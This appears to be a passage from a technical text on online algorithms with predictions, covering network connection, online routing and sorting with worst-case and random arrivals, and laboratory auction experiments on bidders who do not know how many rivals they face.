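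The obvious method, computing the minimum spanning tree for the predicted customers and buying its links as they are needed, can cost far more than the optimum. Suppose 102 customers come, but the list names only two of them, Ann and Bob, plus 100 people who never appear. A direct link between Ann and Bob costs 1.0001. The absent people form a chain between them, with 101 links that cost 1 each. The spanning tree must reach everybody on the list, so it uses the chain and omits the direct link. When Bob arrives after Ann, the planner pays 101 to connect them. The other 100 real customers are very close to Ann and cost 0.01 altogether to connect, so the total is 100 times the optimum.

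Xu and Moseley limit this loss by capping the planner's spending on the predicted route. For each predicted customer after the first, the planner buys a part of that route that costs between one and two times as much as the direct connection. If the customer is still not connected, the planner buys the direct connection too. Connecting Bob then costs about 3 instead of 101. In general, the competitive ratio falls from order η to order log η, which is the best possible with this kind of prediction.

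In their simulations, Xu and Moseley drew the customers from a probability distribution. The new algorithms did better than the baseline even when the predictions were only modestly accurate. As the prediction errors increased, the algorithms did worse, but never much worse than the baseline. The planner could learn good predictions from a few earlier examples.

These results support the theory's account of how performance declines as error increases. But learning from examples works when a fixed distribution generates the customers, because past customers are then a fair guide to future ones. If a new housing estate suddenly changed who was connecting, the simulated results might no longer apply, but the bound of order log η still would.

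### Simulated appointments

A repair service that books appointments has a harder routing problem than the meal service. It must immediately and permanently assign each caller one of n numbered slots, and the technician visits customers in slot order. Computer scientists call this online TSP (after the travelling salesman problem), or online sorting if all the customers live along one road.

An adversary can choose calls that make any booking rule perform badly. Suppose there are 10,000 slots and a road of length 1 with 101 evenly spaced addresses. As long as some address has no booking next to a free slot, the adversary sends the next call from such an address. The service can't place this caller beside another from the same address, so consecutive stops are at least 0.01 apart. If this continues until the slots are full, the technician travels about 100. If every address instead has a booking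 next to a free slot at some point, the adversary sends all the remaining calls from one end of the road. The trips between that end and the other addresses then total at least 50. If all the calls were known in advance, the technician would travel at most 1.

The best possible worst-case ratio for n stops is of order √n, and Aamand and colleagues found a method that achieves it on a road. In simulations against an adversary, their method's ratio approached about 1.4 to 1.5 times √n, or roughly 145 for 10,000 stops. When locations were uniformly random, the ratio grew more slowly than √n in the larger simulations.

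A simple method from 2026 does much better on uniformly random locations. It reserves small groups of slots for different parts of the region, and when a group is full, it uses free slots reserved for other parts, preferably nearby. It works in phases and carries any slots still free at the end of one phase into the next. Its expected competitive ratio is constant in two or more dimensions and of order log n on a road, where no method can improve on that order.

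Simulations of this method drew points independently and uniformly from a line, a square or a higher-dimensional cube, and each reported average came from ten runs. On a line, the ratio was about 3 to 3.5 times log n, but memory limits kept the simulations too small to determine the constant. The proof gives a much larger bound because it allows for a cost of more than 2,700 in each phase, and the number of phases grows with log n.

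In two or more dimensions, the measured ratio stayed roughly constant as the number of stops grew. The shortest route is too hard to compute for so many stops, so these simulations used a comparison route that may be up to twice as long. The true ratios could therefore be up to twice the measured ones.

The method's good performance depends on the uniform distribution. An adversary could send calls from one corner of the square until half the groups are full, and then alternate between that corner and the opposite one. The ratio can then be of order n, because customers from opposite corners end up next to each other in a large part of the schedule, when the technician could have crossed the square once. For 10,000 stops, n is 100 times as large as √n.

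Simulations can also show which parts of a proof matter in practice. A related method by Kalavas, Platanos and Tolias reserves groups of order (ln n)² slots. One proof that it rarely fails uses groups of 800·(ln n)² slots, or about 153,000 when n is a million. In the simulations, the method never failed with groups one hundredth of that size, though a limited number of runs can easily miss a rare failure. Two methods by Hu could not be tested meaningfully because they use parameters of order (log n)⁸ or more. This is already above a billion when n is a million, so at any size a computer could handle, they would turn into a much simpler method.

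### Bidders who don't know the number of rivals

Testing whether participants behave as a theory predicts requires real people, because programmers specify how simulated customers behave. In *Resolving Uncertainty about the Number of Bidders in Independent Private-Value Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) ran first-price sealed-bid auctions with an uncertain number of bidders and compared the seller's revenue when bidders learned the number with the revenue when they did not.

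Concealing the number of bidders raised revenue. With risk-neutral bidders and independent values, theory predicts the same average revenue either way, so the result fits risk-averse bidding better. But higher revenue alone doesn't prove risk aversion, because bidders who misjudged how many rivals they had could also have bid too high.

The individual bids fit the theory less well. Under the theory, certain bids should be strictly higher than others, but fewer than half of all bids met these requirements. Dyer and colleagues therefore reject a narrow interpretation of the equilibrium theory. They also found that most deviations went in the direction that raises revenue when the number of bidders is hidden, and that many were very small.

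A bidder may lose almost nothing by deviating slightly from the predicted bid. In the earlier example of an auction with either two or ten bidders, a risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.5 should bid 0.250 when they know they have one rival and 0.254 when the number is hidden. Someone who bids 0.250 both times violates a strict inequality, but their expected profit hardly changes. The experiment is therefore more useful to a seller deciding whether to announce the number of bidders than to a theorist trying to predict each bid.

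Sellers do not always gain from hiding information. Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren (2005), in *Sealed Bid Auctions with Ambiguity*, tested auctions in which bidders did not know the distribution of their rivals' values, and found that this uncertainty lowered bids in first-price auctions. Uncertainty about the number of rivals and uncertainty about the distribution of their values can thus have opposite effects on revenue.

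Laboratory evidence also raises a problem for mechanisms with a dominant strategy. In theory, bidders with private values should behave equivalently in a second-price auction and in an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions*, report that this equivalence fails systematically in experiments. A designer who relies on a dominant strategy therefore needs to check that people recognise it.

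This may matter even more in the network game, because customers under a ranking have to predict the routes of everyone ranked above them to find their own cheapest path. That is probably harder than bidding one's own value. An operator can't learn from auction experiments how many customers would manage it. To find out, the operator would need to have people choose routes under the actual billing rule and vary who takes part between rounds.
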